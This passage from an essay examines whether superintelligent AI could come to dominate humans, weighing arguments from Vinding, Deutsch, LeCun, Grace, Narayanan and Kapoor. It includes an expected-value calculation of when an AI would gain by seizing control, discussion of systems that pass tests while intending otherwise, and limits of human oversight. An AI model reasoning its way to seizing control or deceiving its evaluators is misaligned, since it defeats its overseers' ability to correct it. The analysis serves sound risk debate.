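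Pope replies that evolution and training differ in relevant ways. Selection acted on genomes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding but can't record what a person learns. People acquire most of their goals during their lives. Training adjusts the network's connections directly, in response to what the network has just done. Pope therefore thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better parallel for training than evolution is. On this view, people who grow up with cheap sweets learn to want them because eating them is rewarding, rather than being creatures that evolution trained for one goal and then released into a new environment.

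His reply is a good reason not to use evolution to estimate how far a machine's goals will stray from its training, but it doesn't show that training won't produce optimisers. Learning within a lifetime also turns babies into adults who make plans, sometimes with goals their parents tried hard to discourage. On either analogy, training could produce a system that pursues goals nobody intended, though the two lead to different estimates of how closely its goals will follow what its trainers reward.

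Unlike evolution, companies also now deliberately train AI systems to act like optimisers, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. Hägele and colleagues point out that this training is necessary because language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. The precedent from evolution therefore matters less for whether AI systems will pursue goals than for whether those goals will be the ones their developers intended.

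## Whether AI could stand to humans as humans stand to other animals

Step 4 of the superintelligence argument is that if AI systems become better than people at almost everything that helps anyone get their way, people will depend on those systems as gorillas now depend on people. The history of other species shows at most that such dependence is possible. To expect it with AI, we need reasons to think that an equally large gap can open between AI and people, and that people would lose control of the AI even though they built it.

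### A change that happens only once

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a one-off. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls this a zero-to-one difference. A cleverer mind could refine astronomers' predictions of planetary motion, which are already very accurate, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to physics. Likewise, AI might help people harvest more energy than they do now, whereas chimpanzees harvest none beyond what they eat.

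Vinding also thinks that most of the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and an engineer arose after humans had evolved, over thousands of years, as the cultural account holds. His reason is that the first humans could presumably have learned modern science if someone had taught them. He infers that one machine with a better brain would achieve far less by itself than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, though he says this is no reason for complacency about AI.

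Bostrom (2009) attributes both social organisation and accumulated knowledge to brains, and suggests that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a machine that supplied much more brain power could speed up much of what people now do slowly, without any new first step.

Vinding's distinction is also a poor guide to power. An army with machine guns and an army with spears both have cumulative technology, so by his standard they differ only in degree, but the army with machine guns would win. Some of the changes ahead may also be first steps. For example, anyone with the right files and hardware can copy a trained AI system, but nobody can copy what a surgeon has learned into another head. Yudkowsky includes abilities of this kind among the thresholds that humans have not crossed.

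Vinding's other argument concerns how widely human ability varies. People worried about AI often picture a scale on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together and a superintelligence is far above both. Vinding checks this picture against chess, where Elo ratings predict results. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker one can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

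1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

He puts an early beginner at about 300, gives Carlsen's highest rating as 2,882, and cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible player.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Rating gap | Weaker player's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen (2,882) | 2,582 | about 0.00004% |
| Expert (2,100) | Carlsen (2,882) | 782 | about 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2,882) | Best possible (3,600) | 718 | about 1.6% |

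People vary far more by this measure than the scale implies, and the best are fairly close to perfection. Vinding accepts that chess is only one game. Grace says it is an open question how much room for improvement there is above human level in the tasks that matter. There is none in noughts and crosses and hardly any in fork design, but she guesses there is a lot overall.

The last row of the table shows that Carlsen, though close to perfect compared with a beginner, would still lose nearly every point to a perfect player. A machine therefore doesn't have to exceed people by as much as people exceed gorillas to beat them consistently. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A weaker player can win with a large enough head start, and people start with nearly all the resources.

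### Minds that could explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks people can in principle understand any idea that another mind could have. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that human brains may be unable to understand some of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that these aids could not provide, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can explain anything that anyone can explain, and guesses that the same will be true of any genuine AI.

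In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at a level where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage. He thinks they lack the relevant knowledge and the wish to acquire it, like someone who would enjoy speaking Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. He also thinks that a sufficiently intricate operation could give an ape a fully human intellect, so for him the important difference between species is the program their brains run.

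Patel objected that it would be strange for people to keep choosing the same low test scores and badly paid jobs that limited ability would produce. Patel has the stronger argument here, because Deutsch could explain any failure to learn as a choice.

Even if Deutsch is right, that would do little to protect people. Vinding quotes a similar argument from Hanson, who says that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can already understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. But a person can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every time. To keep control, people would have to understand a machine's plans before it carried them out.

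### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms he describes that superintelligence could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in 3.65 days. If a committee spent a weekend reading its proposal, it would have the equivalent of 200 days to prepare for their questions. Given time, people might be able to understand every thought it had and still never catch up.

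Speed helps less when a task involves waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of trials with patients. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the four years to about 15 days, but the drug would still take just over six years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much new knowledge, from medicine to economic policy, will probably require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies are unlikely to let AI developers expand these experiments rapidly. This limit is much weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as looking for security flaws.

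A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best at tasks that can be divided into parts. Suppose a person takes between 8 and 12 minutes to find a fact online, with every time in that range equally likely. If ten people search separately, the first to find it will take about 8.4 minutes on average. One person sped up tenfold would need about one minute.

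Adding more minds can also bring diminishing returns. A commenter on the reading group's notes estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies of an AI that shared their memories might overcome poor organisation, but if the easy discoveries are gone, a million artificial scientists would face the same problem as human ones.

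A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do work that other animals can't. Pablo and Leo's wiki entry *Quality superintelligence* adds that it would think at least as fast as a typical person. Deutsch's argument rules out this form of superintelligence if it means having ideas that people could never understand. But Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually develop the others, and speed and numbers require no new kind of thought. Someone who denies that the gap between humans and chimpanzees can recur therefore still has to consider what a very large number of very fast minds could do.

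### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people but denies that they will rule over people. He argued on Twitter that equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk. He says the smartest people are not in charge and mostly don't want to be. Politicians and business leaders, for example, often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of these staff have no desire to replace them. He attributes some people's desire to dominate to human evolution in social groups with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, he argues, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack them. He expects engineers to design AI that, like those staff, is smarter than the people it works for and has no desire to replace them.

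Grace adds that elected representatives seem to be only slightly more intelligent than average, and that elephants do not rule gnats. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone brings power. They apply less to a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would also be better than people at persuading, bargaining and forming alliances. Many successful politicians are exceptionally good at these things, whatever they score on intelligence tests.

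The usual reply to LeCun is that control can be useful even to a machine with no drive to dominate. Suppose a system cares only about finishing a project and has a 90% chance of doing so within the limits people set. If it seized control first, its chance would rise to 99%, but a failed attempt would get it shut down. Seizing control is the better plan only if the attempt has more than a 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 91%, chance of working. If people's limits reduced the chance of finishing the project to 30%, the attempt would need only about a 30% chance of working. A more capable system would be more likely to seize control successfully, though it might also find it easier to finish the project within the limits.

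Grace reaches a calmer conclusion by similar reasoning. She writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but that it is laughably difficult. It would probably be easier for a machine, but she sees no demonstration that it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals. She also notes that systems with short-term goals have little reason to gather power, just as someone in the middle of a timed chess game has no reason to start saving for a coach.

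LeCun is therefore wrong if he thinks that lacking a drive to dominate guarantees that a machine won't seek control. But the usefulness of power doesn't guarantee that it will, because its reason to seek control depends on its goals, its alternatives and its chance of success. It also depends on whether AI systems pursue goals consistently enough for this kind of calculation to describe them. LeCun's comparison with human staff is also weak because some dictators began as trusted subordinates. Rivals and laws also restrain ambitious advisers, so their usual loyalty is not good evidence of how a machine would behave if nobody could restrain it.

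### Designers and owners

AI developers choose what a system learns, test it before release and own resources it needs in order to think. They can also examine its internal workings and switch it off. Gorillas had none of these advantages over the ancestors of humans. The differences favour people, provided that they use them and the system can't get round them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to use them, because people won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has earned their trust. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They would therefore stop a machine that followed orders so literally before it could take over the world's resources.

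This is a good argument about machines that would misbehave during testing, but a weaker one about machines that could wait, since a system that understood the tests would have a reason to pass them whatever it planned to do later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that people can look inside a system, use other AI to detect deception and add protections outside the model, such as limits on what it can access.

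They also think that carelessness often costs companies money. For example, among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence to operate. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large omission when the question is who ends up in control, since governments that fear a rival may rush to deploy AI, and military AI may have access to weapons.

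Ownership gives people another advantage. Grace observes that a person's power in a modern society depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or let them vote. People may decline to do any of these things for AI systems. If an AI's owners keep everything it earns, it can't grow rich by working. But this barrier depends on people's willingness to maintain it, and Grace sees a risk that very persuasive systems could talk people into giving them power. Owners might also give them power for profit, since a firm that let an AI sign contracts by itself could outpace one that required a lawyer's approval.

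### Learning from people and from copies

Unlike early humans, AI systems can learn from what people have written, so they don't have to repeat thousands of generations of discovery. This advantage weakens the objection that a clever mind without a society can achieve little. But some knowledge is hard to get from reading. Organisations rely on a lot of know-how that nobody has written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to have to acquire it sector by sector, sometimes one organisation at a time. Because AI systems learn from people, they and humans also start with much the same science, whereas gorillas have none.

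The ability to copy a trained system favours AI more clearly. In Henrich's model, with the same figures as in the Tasmanian example, a group of ten people loses about 4.1 points of skill per generation. If copying were perfect but the members' results still varied as much, the same group would gain about 2.9 points. AI systems may also be able to share memories, so that if one learned to repair a pump, the others would know how too.

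Copies also share faults. If three independent inspectors each miss a defect 10% of the time, all three will miss it in only 0.1% of cases. If the inspectors are instead copies that always miss the same defects, the figure is 10%. Shared faults would help people defeat a group of copies, since a trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest. But they would hurt people who relied on one copy to check another.

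### People with AI tools

Gorillas can't use human technology against humans, but people can use AI. Grace therefore thinks we should compare AI agents with people who have the best AI tools of the time. In 2015, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist, but in late 2022 it might have been hardly faster than an artist using an image generator.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people became powerful through technology, and they make this central to their case. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, yet can change the planet's climate. They regard AI as another technology that people can use, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

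Based on this view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit at both. Experiments in which AI persuades people to give to charity would not settle the prediction about persuasion, since people often give voluntarily. Even if both predictions hold, an AI system could still be far better than people at hacking or designing weapons. If either fails, people would lose one reason for confidence but might still have others.

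Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. A human partner can also slow an AI system down. If the system makes a decision in one minute and a person takes nine minutes to check it, the two together take ten times as long as the AI alone. That hardly matters when a company spends months deciding where to build a factory, and Grace thinks that people with tools may do nearly as well as AI agents at large, important tasks. But during a cyberattack, a nine-minute delay could decide the outcome.

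Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, the person usually either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which leave people in overall control without having to check each step. This could work well if problems develop slowly enough for people to notice them, or if the automatic safeguards are designed to catch the fast ones.

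Their argument is also weaker for AI than for most earlier technology, because AI agents may have goals, and a tool such as a rifle has none. If they do, people who use some AI agents to restrain others have to be able to trust the ones they use, since access to a technology keeps people powerful only if it does what they ask.

### Needing each other

People have little practical need for gorillas, but AI systems need people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. A system that got rid of people too early would soon stop working. Farmers look after bees because they need them to pollinate crops, and an AI system might have similar reasons to look after people. Greater capability alone doesn't lead to conflict, because it could make it easier for the system to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as overpower them.

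But this kind of dependence can end. People kept large numbers of horses for ploughing and transport, but far fewer once they had engines. Robots that could build and maintain power stations would weaken people's position in the same way. Meanwhile, people might come to rely on AI for more and more of what they need, so they would lose more by switching it off.

Being useful to machines would not put people in control, just as being useful to humans does not put cattle in control. If machines depended on people, people would have more say than cattle have only while they could withhold something the machines needed and manage for a time without what the machines provided.
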